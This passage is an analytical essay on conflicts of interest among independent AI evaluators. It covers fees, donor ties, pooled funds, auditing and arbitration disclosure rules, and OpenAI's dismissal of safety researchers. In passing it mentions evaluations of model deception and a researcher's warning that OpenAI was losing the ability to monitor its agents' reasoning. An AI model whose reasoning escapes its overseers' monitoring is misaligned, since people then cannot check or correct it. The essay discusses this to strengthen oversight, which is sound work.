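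Someone who thinks disclosure is inadequate might say this order is backwards. An auditor at AAL-1 has a few weeks and little evidence, so her conclusions depend more on judgment, which a tie can influence. An auditor at AAL-3 has years of records, and an oversight body can inspect her work. The order makes more sense if readers treat an AAL-1 report as the modest claim it is. The paper's examples include a statement that a three-week test found no evidence that a model could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A biased auditor can do less harm with such a statement than with a general assurance that a company is safe. But developers and journalists may repeat the statement without its limits.

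### Paid and unpaid evaluation

METR and Apollo Research take opposite positions on whether evaluators should charge developers. METR refuses payment from AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, said that METR values independence and trustworthiness, and that part of its role is to assess developers' arguments about the safety of their own models. These arguments increasingly depend on details of how a company trained a model and built its safeguards, so METR often has to decide whether to believe a complicated explanation. An evaluator paid by the company would have a reason to believe it too easily.

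This policy makes it harder to hire. METR needs people who might otherwise work for developers, whose pay Barnes described as "skyrocketing", and has to raise the money for their salaries from donors. Its fundraising has gone well recently. According to CNBC, METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and announced roughly $71 million in commitments for six months of 2026. But few evaluators could count on raising that much, and donors can lose interest.

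Apollo Research generally asks clients to pay fair market value. It believes evaluators should be fairly paid and wants evaluation to become a thriving field modelled on larger, well-established industries. It describes this fee policy as an arrangement for now, until the field reaches "an ideal state where other mechanisms may be promising". It also has rules on result-dependent fees and recusal, and refuses any work that would misrepresent its research.

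Fairness is another argument for charging developers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, notes that AI companies stand to gain the most from advanced AI, so arguably they should bear most of the cost of evaluating it. If a wealthy developer gets its model tested for nothing, donors are paying for part of its safety work.

The obvious weakness of Apollo Research's policy is repeat business. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on continuous demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. Brundage and colleagues report that other professions limit this dependence by capping the share of a firm's fees that can come from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. An evaluator funded entirely by fees would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%. METR lists five AI companies with which it has piloted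 risk assessments. An evaluator funded equally by those five alone would get 20% of its income from each and could hardly afford to lose one.

METR's policy also has weaknesses, because free model access can be worth as much as a fee. METR used $400,000 of credits in the Hugging Face investigation, which is within the estimated cost range of an entire AAL-1 audit. The credits are still less of a temptation than money, because METR can't pay salaries with them.

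Both organisations also need developers to give them access to unreleased models, so METR's policy removes only one of the two ways a developer can put pressure on an evaluator. The policy is worthwhile if donors will pay instead, but it is a weak reason to distrust everything a paid evaluator publishes.

### Donors with stakes in developers

An evaluator funded by donations may depend on people who own part of a developer. METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier AI companies doesn't mention investors. Barnes wrote that even when METR was still open to donations from these employees, it excluded senior decision-makers and kept such donations below half of its funding.

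METR's published list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first major funding round and that Schmidt had taken part. The announcement doesn't show whether either man still owns shares, and the investments are not evidence that anyone has tried to influence METR.

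An allegation by the writer Kevin Bass spread online in September 2026. He claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, another investor in the 2021 round, helped fund the foundation Good Ventures and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which in turn supported METR. Protos described the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it had not evaluated whether the claim was true.

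Some of the claim has support. Protos cited Forbes reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic, possibly as much as 0.8% of the company, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 0.8% stake would be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not gone to his organisation.

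The link to METR is weaker. METR doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but its list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds whose donors it doesn't name. Readers therefore can't confirm the link or rule it out.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and about $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Moskovitz and Tuna, whose foundation might have less to give away if Anthropic did badly. Epoch AI compares Anthropic's models with competing ones.

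This is a much weaker tie than a fee. For it to bias a comparison, Epoch AI's staff would have to think about the foundation's shares, expect their findings to affect the shares' value, and worry that a donor would punish them. By contrast, Anthropic could end an evaluator's contract on its own. But a donor that provides much of an evaluator's budget could still bias its work, especially if the donor's wealth depends heavily on one developer.

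METR's *Why donate?* offers a partial answer by proposing a wide range of independent donors, so that METR doesn't depend on any one of them. Readers can't check how well this works because METR's donor list doesn't give amounts. Epoch AI, by contrast, gives the amount and month of each donation of at least $70,000. An evaluator could go further by asking its largest donors whether they hold shares in developers and publishing the answers. If a donor with a large stake in a developer provided a large part of the evaluator's budget, the evaluator could limit how much it takes from that donor or stop accepting the money.

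### How a pooled fund would work

Another way to separate evaluators from developers' money is to collect it in a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that the leading AI companies pay into such a fund and that it choose and pay the assessors. The money would reach an assessor in these steps:

1. Each company contributes a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The authors suggest 0.05%, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. Philanthropists can add more.
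2. An independent nonprofit holds the money and takes advice from industry and civil society.
3. The nonprofit decides who qualifies as an assessor. It might ask for experience in attacking models to find their weaknesses and for good internal security.
4. The fund selects a qualified assessor for each company and pays it.
5. The developer gives the assessor secure access, and the assessor does the work.
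6. If the developer interferes, the assessor reports this through a protected channel, and a company that retaliates faces sanctions.

After a set period, assessors would also rotate to a different company, so that long partnerships don't make them dependent.

The fourth step is the important one. Under a direct contract, an assessor who writes a harsh report about OpenAI may lose OpenAI's business. Under the proposal, OpenAI has already paid, and the fund decides who gets the next assignment. This gives the assessor a reason to please the fund, which is an improvement if the fund rewards accuracy. A formula sets each company's contribution, so a company can't reduce it after a bad report unless it leaves the scheme.

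The scheme is voluntary, so a developer could leave. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, to start the fund by convening the founding members and providing the initial money. The companies would lose the power to choose their own assessors but would still have some collective influence over how much money the fund has and perhaps over who runs it. A compulsory levy would solve part of this problem, and a fund with a large reserve could survive one company's departure.

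The fund also wouldn't control assessors' access to models. A developer that disliked its assessor could respond slowly, provide poor documentation or withhold a model. The sanctions in the sixth step would matter most here, but a nonprofit without legal powers could do little more than criticise the developer publicly or expel it.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, regulators, levies on the industry and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Insurers are attractive funders because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that a serious AI failure could cause harm across many countries at once, which makes AI harder to insure than cars. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular funding model because there is so little evidence. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat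 is one of the few direct tests of changing who pays and assigns an auditor.

Anthropic also says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. For now, CNBC reported, it is paying directly for the embedded evaluators from Accenture because of the "importance and urgency" of the work. If developers keep deciding that the work is too urgent to wait for such funding, direct payment could become normal before the alternatives exist.

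### Rules from financial auditing

Supporters of stricter rules often point to Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was supposed to check its accounts on behalf of investors, but Enron also paid the firm millions of dollars in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Challenging Enron's accounts would have put both the consulting income and the audit fee at risk.

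After Enron and other scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Section 201 bars an audit firm from selling certain other services to a company it audits, such as bookkeeping, financial information system design and management functions. Under section 203, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must rotate off after five years. Under section 206, a firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit as an employee of the firm within the previous year.

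Congress decided that some combinations of roles were too risky even if investors knew about them, so none of these rules is mainly about disclosure. Companies still pay their own auditors, and although Congress gave control over hiring them to a committee of independent directors, an audit firm can still lose a client by being too strict.

The limit on other services would also work well for AI evaluation. Accenture, for example, would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic's safeguards and promoting Anthropic's tools. The rule would have little effect on specialist nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio, since they don't sell consulting to developers on Accenture's scale. It might discourage large firms from entering a field that needs more people, but those firms also have the most other business to protect.

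Rotation would work for individuals. Someone who led the tests of OpenAI's models could lead the tests of Anthropic's models next, and most of her skills would still be useful. The limit would have to be much shorter than five years, though. METR has been a separate organisation only since 2023, so nobody there could have reached a five-year limit by the end of 2026.

Rotating whole organisations, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest, would be much harder. The AI Evaluator Forum had eight founding members, and evaluators specialise. According to Brundage and colleagues, Apollo Research focuses on deception, SecureBio on biological risks and Transluce on methods that examine a model's inner workings. If SecureBio had to stop testing OpenAI's models after two years, its replacement might know far less about virology. Because there are few firms and clients, a 10% or 15% limit on revenue from one developer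 is also unrealistic for most evaluators that charge fees, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

Cooling-off periods would be awkward both for people moving from developers to evaluators and for those moving the other way. Many of METR's staff have worked for developers. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that they include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Making a former OpenAI employee wait a year before evaluating OpenAI seems bearable if she can evaluate other companies in the meantime. A wait of several years would deprive evaluators of people who know how these companies operate.

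People also leave evaluators to work for developers. Sarbanes–Oxley deals with such moves in auditing by disqualifying the audit firm, but that approach could backfire in a field with so few firms. If METR couldn't evaluate OpenAI for a year after one of its staff took a senior job there, OpenAI could get rid of an evaluator it found too critical by hiring someone from it. A better rule would require individual staff to tell their employer as soon as they begin discussing a job with a developer, and to stop evaluating that developer immediately.

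A ban on owning shares in developers can also apply to AI evaluators, but many developers are private companies, so former employees often can't sell their shares at short notice. Apollo Research's recusal rule works better in such cases because it doesn't require a sale.

### Would separation cost too much skill and access?

The main objection to strict rules is that they would leave evaluations to people with less skill or less access. The earlier figures partly support this objection, since they imply that a rule would make evaluations worse if it replaced a skilled evaluator who has a known bias with an unskilled one who has no ties.

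But most rules don't have to force that choice. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit. They recognise that a lead auditor might then lead in name only, while a subcontractor does all the real work. They therefore suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Koivula and Tlaie also want a "four-eyes" rule, under which a second person checks important work.

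Recusal can also be narrow. Transformer, an AI news publication, covers the same small industry with few staff. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* says that a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not directly cover that company but may write about the wider industry. An evaluation organisation with 40 staff could usually follow the same rule by moving one person to another project. The rule is harder to follow for a team of three virologists, and an organisation that makes an exception there could explain why, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for any departure from best practice.

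Money could also reduce the shortage. If five companies each paid only $10 million into a pooled fund, the $50 million would cover about 80 to 170 audits at the estimated price of AAL-1. The money couldn't buy that many good audits at once, because only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating leading models, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. Over several years, however, steady funding could pay for training and attract people from other fields, so strict rules that would be damaging in 2026 may be workable later.

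Governments are another source of skilled people without commercial ties. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million, which makes it larger than METR and Apollo Research combined. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that publicly accountable bodies should take a bigger role in developing evaluations when companies and outside evaluators both have incentives that conflict with preventing a serious risk. Public bodies are expensive and can be slow, and much of the expertise is in the private sector. They may also face political pressure to favour a national industry, but they don't depend on contracts from developers to survive.

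The objection about access is harder to answer, because developers can choose evaluators who ask for less. If METR demanded the right to publish everything and another evaluator didn't, a developer could invite the other one. A single strict evaluator might therefore lose access without improving anything. Common terms among evaluators would help, since a developer that rejected them would have to turn down most competent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do when they qualify or withhold their opinion on a company's accounts. A developer would then gain less by keeping auditors out.

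Strict rules are therefore most reasonable where evaluations would lose little skill or access, as is usually the case with rules on shares, consulting contracts and marriages. But nearly every experienced evaluator has former colleagues, classmates or acquaintances at several developers, and if each of those ties required recusal, most evaluation teams would have nobody left.

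## Familiarity in a small field of experts

Familiarity is acquaintance that comes from working in the same small field, without a close personal or financial relationship. For example, two people may have sat on the same conference panel, had the same supervisor or reviewed each other's papers.

### Why acquaintance might not count

One argument for ignoring acquaintance is that the field is small. As Andrew Freedman and Robin Bloomfield told NPR, it consists of a few dozen organisations, and people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths. If acquaintance were a conflict of interest, almost every evaluator would have a conflict with every large developer, and the term would no longer identify the people whose judgment is most at risk.

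Full disclosure would also hide the serious ties among the trivial ones. Suppose six people test an OpenAI model, and each knows 40 people at the company. A complete list has 240 entries. Two are a husband and a close friend on the team that built the model, and the other 238 are people from conferences and old projects. A reader who spends a minute on each entry needs four hours to be sure of finding both. Most readers will give up, and so might the manager who decides who works on what.

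Acquaintance also gives an evaluator little reason to be lenient. The National Academies committee judged relationships partly by their length and closeness, and an evaluator's relationship with someone she has met twice is neither long nor close. If her report disappoints that person, she loses neither a friend nor any money. If she knows people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about equally well, she has no reason to favour one company. Acquaintance may even make her more careful, because an evaluator who plays down a danger in a small field will keep meeting people who know she did it.

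Evaluators learn how models work partly by talking to the people who build them. If every such conversation required a public notice, some evaluators would have fewer of them, and some engineers would avoid evaluators.

Someone who accepts this argument can still ask evaluators to disclose close friends, partners and financial ties, but not their other acquaintances.

### The reply: shared blind spots

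One reply is that bias doesn't have to come from a particular relationship. People who trained together, work in the same buildings and believe the same things may all overlook the same danger, even if none of them is favouring anyone.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how this could happen. People worried about catastrophic risks from AI have built their own alternative to academia, where young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field. Many prominent researchers credit the same writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, with persuading them to join. Newcomers compete for places on the same training programme, MATS, whose applications rose about twentyfold in three years. Most of the nonprofits rely on donors who share their worries and very often have strong ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as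 possible with its money.

A blind spot matters most when readers count on several evaluators to catch each other's mistakes. In the earlier invented example, a skilled evaluator with no ties missed 20% of dangerous models. If a second evaluator is equally skilled and makes her mistakes independently, only 4% of dangerous models get past both (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that 10% of dangerous models fall into a blind spot that both evaluators share. Each evaluator misses all of these, plus about 11% of the rest, which again makes about 20% in total (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11). But about 11% of dangerous models now get past both (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11²), nearly three times as many as before. Adding more evaluators from the same background barely helps. About 0.03% of dangerous models would get past all of five independent evaluators, compared with about 10% for five who share the blind spot.

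Individual disclosure or recusal can't solve this, because the colleague who takes over has the same blind spot. An evaluation organisation would have to bring in people from elsewhere. Anka Reuel, a PhD candidate at Stanford who works on AI evaluations, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can also act as evaluators. If so, the field extends beyond specialist organisations, and evaluators with close ties may be easier to replace.

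Outsiders have disadvantages too. Universities can't match developers' salaries or computing power, and academics often have no access to unreleased models. Academics also have blind spots. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off the study of AI alignment as "very fringe". A team that mixes insiders and outsiders would probably do better than a team of only one or the other, since its members are less likely to miss the same things.

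The size of the shared blind spot is unclear. Transformer's evidence covers how the field trains and funds its people and publishes their work, but doesn't show how often evaluators at different organisations miss the same danger. The direction of the bias is also unclear. Years of friendly contact with developers might make evaluators too trusting, while a shared belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic might make them too quick to see a threat.

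Usually only insiders know about a tie between an evaluator and a developer, though they sometimes excuse it by saying that everyone knows. A hospital manager who reads METR's report on a model won't know that METR works in the same building as some developers' staff unless METR tells her.

She doesn't need 240 names, though. The evaluator could tell her in one standing sentence that its staff know people at all the large developers through past jobs, training and shared offices. That would be too vague for a marriage, but about as specific as a reader needs for ordinary acquaintance. It would also remind her that several evaluators who agree may not be fully independent of each other.

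### *Halliburton v Chubb*

Arbitrators, the private judges whom the parties to a dispute appoint and pay, have argued about this problem for years. Companies like to appoint arbitrators who know their trade, and some trades have few such people. In *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020), the UK Supreme Court had to decide what an arbitrator must tell one company about his work for another.

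The case began with the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. Halliburton, which had done cementing and monitoring work on the well, paid about $1.1 billion to settle private claims and then claimed on its insurance with Chubb. Chubb refused to pay, partly because it considered the settlement unreasonable. Under the policy, three arbitrators in London had to decide the dispute. Each side chose one, but those two couldn't agree on a chairman. In June 2015 the High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison, whom Chubb had proposed and Halliburton had opposed. Rokison had already disclosed that he had sat as an arbitrator in several cases involving Chubb and was sitting in two more.

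In December 2015, Rokison accepted an appointment from Chubb in another dispute over the same disaster. Transocean, the rig's owner, was claiming on its own policy, and Chubb was defending itself on much the same grounds. Rokison told Transocean about the Halliburton case but didn't tell Halliburton about his new appointment. In August 2016 he joined a third tribunal, in a dispute between Transocean and a different insurer. Halliburton discovered both appointments that November.

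Rokison said it hadn't occurred to him that he needed to tell Halliburton, and both sides believed him. He apologised and offered to step down if the two sides could agree on a replacement. Chubb opposed his resignation because of the delay and cost, and Halliburton asked the courts to remove him.

Halliburton's complaint was largely about unequal knowledge. Chubb could put evidence and arguments to Rokison in the Transocean case and see how he reacted, while Halliburton didn't know the case existed.

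The court held that arbitrators have a legal duty to disclose anything that would or might reasonably make them appear biased. It judged appearances from the viewpoint of a fair-minded and informed observer who is "neither complacent nor unduly sensitive or suspicious". An arbitrator must disclose a fact if this observer might reasonably conclude from it that there was a real possibility of bias, but a court will remove the arbitrator only if the observer would actually reach that conclusion.

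Rokison had broken the duty to disclose, but the court let him stay. By the hearing in January 2017, the observer would have known that the law had been unclear and that Rokison had made an honest mistake. The observer would also have known that the Transocean cases would probably be decided on a narrow question about the wording of the policy, so Chubb was unlikely to gain anything from the overlap.

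William Park, the arbitrator whom Halliburton had appointed, was less forgiving: he refused to join the tribunal's decision in Chubb's favour and wrote of his "profound disquiet about the arbitration's fairness". Yet Halliburton had appointed Park in three disputes arising from the disaster, against different insurers, without formally disclosing it. People in a small field can apparently find an opponent's overlapping appointments troubling while considering their own normal, which is a good reason to have someone else decide which ties matter.

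### Trades in which everyone really does know

Two trade bodies asked the court not to impose this duty on their members. The Grain and Feed Trade Association explained that goods often pass through a chain of contracts, and that traders regularly send the related disputes to the same arbitrators. The London Maritime Arbitrators Association said that parties in its field repeatedly use the same small pool of specialists, and that one incident often leads to several disputes.

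The court accepted that if overlapping appointments are customary in a trade, and the people who use its arbitrators know and accept this, an arbitrator has no duty to disclose them. But it found no such custom in insurance disputes like Chubb's. Insurers go through these arbitrations often, but a company making a claim may be in its first and can't be expected to know what regular participants take for granted.

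Both sides of the argument about AI evaluators can use this reasoning. Staff at METR and OpenAI resemble the grain traders because they know how small their field is and deal with each other repeatedly. A member of the public is more like a company making its first insurance claim. So evaluators and developers may not need to tell each other about acquaintances between their staff, but readers should be told in some form.

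The court also suggested that a trade could state its customs in its rules, so that nobody has to prove them in a dispute. The AI Evaluator Forum could do the same by publishing a list of ties that evaluators don't need to disclose. Readers would then know that evaluators who leave conference acquaintances out of a report aren't hiding them.

The judgment also gives some support to concerns about long lists of trivial ties. The court noted that lawyers sometimes challenge an arbitrator for tactical reasons, hoping to delay a case or get a more sympathetic arbitrator. It repeated an earlier warning that a judge would be as wrong to give in to a frivolous objection as to ignore a serious one. A developer that disliked a report could make similar tactical objections based on the author's acquaintances.

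### The red, orange and green lists

The International Bar Association's *IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024) sort common situations into coloured lists to help arbitrators decide what to disclose. Arbitrators use the guidelines widely, though they aren't law. The red list separates conflicts the parties can agree to overlook from those they can't.

| List | Examples | Consequence |
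|---|---|---|
| Red, non-waivable | The arbitrator is a director of one party, or has a significant financial or personal interest in it | She can't serve, even if everyone agrees |
| Red, waivable | She owns shares in a party that is a private company, or a close family member has a significant financial interest in a party | She can serve only if all parties know about the conflict and expressly agree |
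| Orange | She used to work for a party, or a close friend is one of its managers or directors | She must disclose the tie, and can serve if no party objects within 30 days |
| Green | She spoke at the same conference as a party's lawyer, or has a social media connection with a party | She doesn't need to disclose it |

An arbitrator who isn't sure whether to disclose something should disclose it. The International Bar Association stresses that disclosure doesn't imply a conflict, and that an arbitrator who discloses a tie still considers herself impartial. Arbitrators don't have to disclose connections on the green list, which are so slight that no reasonable party could object to them.

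The colour of a financial tie or friendship depends on the details. A small holding in a publicly traded company is green, a material one is orange, and shares in a private company are red. A close friendship with a party's manager or director is orange, but friendship with an ordinary employee isn't on the lists, so the arbitrator has to judge that case herself. Enmity towards a party's manager or director is also orange, which would cover a former employee with a grudge.

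The orange list includes having represented a party only if it happened within the past three years, but it sets no time limit for past employment or close friendship.

The association has become less willing to accept a field's small size as a reason not to disclose ties. The 2014 edition of its guidelines, which the UK Supreme Court quoted, said that arbitrators in trades with small specialist pools didn't have to disclose repeated appointments by the same party if everyone involved should have known the custom. The 2024 edition says that disclosure in such trades "may still be desirable", although the scope and consequences of disclosure may differ.

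### How AI evaluation differs from arbitration

The lists depend on having two parties with opposed interests. If an arbitrator discloses a friendship with one side, the other side's lawyers will ask questions and object if they are worried. In an AI evaluation, the developer may hear about the tie beforehand but has no reason to object to one that is likely to benefit it. Members of the public might object, but they usually learn about the evaluation only when the report appears.

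The orange list would therefore be less useful in AI evaluation. An arbitrator can treat 30 days of silence as acceptance because the parties received her disclosure and had a chance to respond. Readers of an evaluation report may never have seen it, so their silence means very little. Disclosure could still help them decide how far to trust the report, but they would have no say in who did the work. An outside reviewer could object on their behalf if the evaluator told the reviewer about its ties to the developer before testing began.

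The waivable red list would hardly work, because OpenAI can't agree on the public's behalf to ignore an evaluator's shares in OpenAI. Unless a public body could consent, an evaluator should treat everything on the red list as a reason for recusal. This would be stricter than both the arbitration rule and Brundage and colleagues' rule on shares.

AI evaluation otherwise resembles arbitration. Arbitrators work in private, often with no appeal against their findings, and may depend on the parties for future appointments. The UK Supreme Court thought that this privacy "puts a premium on frank disclosure". Evaluators who test unreleased models are in a similar position, because few outsiders can check their work.

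The International Bar Association also says that an arbitrator must decline the appointment or resign if professional secrecy rules forbid her to disclose something she ought to disclose. By the same standard, an evaluator who had promised a developer not to reveal an important tie would have to refuse the evaluation.

### Open Philanthropy's relationship list

As a compromise, an organisation can disclose more ties internally than externally. Coefficient Giving, whose staff often have ties to the organisations it funds, described such a system when it was called Open Philanthropy.

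Staff who investigate grants each keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with that work. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, people who provide financial support, former employers, and professional mentors and mentees. Staff also add anything else that might cause a conflict, and update the list at least once a year. Ordinary acquaintances aren't among the named categories.

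Open Philanthropy's legal team then decides which of these ties are material, consulting the organisation's leaders and sometimes the investigator. Depending on the tie, the investigator may have to tell the others who approve the grant, let an independent reviewer assess it, or withdraw from the investigation. The legal team considers how strong the conflict is, whether a suitable replacement is available, and how great the risk of bias or apparent unfairness is.

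This avoids two weaknesses of self-reporting. An investigator can list a friend without first deciding whether the friendship affects her judgment, which she is badly placed to assess. She also has a reason to be thorough, since Open Philanthropy promises never to hold excessive disclosure against anyone but may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue.

Including mentors is also sensible, because a mentor's good opinion can affect an evaluator's next job even if the two are not friends. In a field where many people learned from the same few researchers, conflict forms that ask only about family and finances would miss some important relationships.

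An evaluation organisation could copy most of this, although a small one might need a board member or an outside lawyer to do the legal team's job. The main weakness is that the public doesn't see the list and has to trust the organisation to disclose what matters. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria and describing the material ties and safeguards in each report.

### Sorting six ties

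Suppose a nonprofit is about to test an OpenAI model, and six of its staff each have one tie to the company. The table sorts these ties by how close and recent they are, how much money is at stake, and how much the person can influence the result.

| Tie to OpenAI | Closeness | Recency | Money at stake | Role in the evaluation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met an engineer on a conference panel | Slight | Two years ago | None | Leads the tests | No notice |
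| Wrote a paper with a researcher | Moderate | Last year | None | Designs some tests | Internal notice |
| Has a mentor who works there | Fairly close | Continuing | None directly | Maintains the test software | Internal notice |
| Used to work there | Moderate | Left 18 months ago | None, having sold all shares | Interprets results | Public disclosure |
| Has a close friend on the team that built the model | Very close | Continuing | None | Interprets results and negotiates redactions | Recusal from both tasks |
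| Is married to an employee with unvested equity | Closest | Continuing | Large | Any | Recusal from the whole evaluation |

Few people would want a notice about the conference panel, even though this evaluator has the most influence over the tests. That would change if the engineer became OpenAI's contact for the evaluation and the two spent weeks working together. Embedded evaluators in particular may become friends with a developer's staff during the project, so they should update their lists as it proceeds. Arbitrators likewise have a continuing duty to disclose.

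Co-authorship is a borderline case even under the International Bar Association's guidelines. Having worked professionally with a party's manager is on the Green List, but having acted as joint counsel with a party's lawyer in the past three years is on the Orange List. An internal notice takes almost no effort, and the manager who receives it can ask whether the co-authors are still writing together.

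The mentor would appear on Open Philanthropy's list but not on any of the International Bar Association's lists. An internal notice seems enough for someone who only maintains the software. If she were interpreting the results, readers would have good reason to want to know that her mentor's employer was being tested.

People disagree more about the former employee. Arbitrators would disclose the old job however long ago it ended. Brundage and colleagues would impose a cooling-off period. Supporters of disclosure would let her interpret results straight away and tell readers where she used to work. After 18 months, and with no shares left, disclosure seems reasonable, especially if a colleague checks her ambiguous cases. It would be much less convincing if she had left a month ago and helped train the model.

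The positions differ most on the close friend. METR might keep her on the project if nobody else had her skills, while stricter critics would replace her. Under the table, she could not do the two tasks that depend most on judgment, but she could build tools or run fixed tests. The report should then disclose the friendship and describe the safeguard. If she had only been maintaining the software from the start, an internal notice might have been enough.

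The spouse is the easiest case. Suppose an evaluator's husband works at OpenAI and will receive $600,000 of its shares over the next three years if he stays. If her report delays a release and the shares fall by 5%, their household loses $30,000. He can't sell these unvested shares because he doesn't own them yet, so the couple can't end the tie unless he gives them up or leaves his job. Arbitrators would put a significant interest of this kind on the waivable red list, but the public has no way to waive it.

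Even if she is recused from testing OpenAI's models, the shares still create a conflict when she tests a competitor's. A harsh report on an Anthropic model, for example, might help OpenAI, her husband's employer. Transformer's rule for journalists would permit her to test that model, because it bars reporters only from covering a spouse's company directly. But an evaluator can do more damage to a competitor than a journalist who writes about the industry in general, so the organisation should at least disclose the marriage in its reports on OpenAI's competitors.

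### OpenAI's dismissals

All of these rules assume that evaluators and developers' staff may talk to each other. A developer and its employees can disagree about how, as a dispute at OpenAI showed in October 2026. Around the start of that month, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation.

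Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

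Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' letter to OpenAI said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. Wang, however, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for work and the IT department had failed to remove it.

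OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. They said OpenAI was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and remained committed to embedding outside assessors. OpenAI also said the three had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group.

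Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI hasn't publicly described what information Korbak or Balesni allegedly mishandled, and METR declined to comment. Even if some of the alleged misconduct had nothing to do with evaluators, that part might concern only Wang and wouldn't show what the other two did. But the researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed, and a company may have good legal or ethical reasons not to publish details about former employees. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, sympathises with the researchers but concedes that the known facts fit both a pretext for firing whistleblowers and a breach so serious that OpenAI had to act.

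The dismissals may discourage contact in either case. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

Clear rules would help evaluators too. A developer could say which employees may speak to an evaluator, what they may share and who can approve exceptions. The evaluator could keep a record of conversations about the model during the project. It would then be easier to tell whether an old friend was also an unofficial source of information, and an employee assigned to answer METR's questions could show that he had done only that.

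The dispute also gives evaluators a reason to be careful about what they disclose to developers. A list of employees with friends at METR would be very useful to a developer looking for a leak, and the developer might suspect innocent employees because of their friendships. An evaluator can disclose the kind of tie and the safeguard in place without naming the friend. If OpenAI needs the name to keep the friend away from the evaluation, he can tell OpenAI himself.

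## When the developer says nothing about a conflict

A developer often knows about an evaluator's ties to it, and may have created them. If the developer hires the evaluator anyway and never mentions the ties, the evaluator may feel it has nothing left to disclose. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture were in roughly this position in September 2026.

### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

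In December 2025, the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large organisations adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Amodei said that Accenture's use of Claude Code, a programming tool, would be "our largest ever deployment". The companies also planned joint products for banks, healthcare providers and public bodies, and agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture where they would design more.

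On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would also supply its first embedded evaluators. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's experience of installing AI for businesses would help it evaluate Claude, because Accenture understands how businesses use AI in practice. NPR reported that neither company's press release acknowledged or addressed the potential conflict of interest. When NPR asked for comment, Anthropic didn't respond and Accenture referred NPR to the releases.

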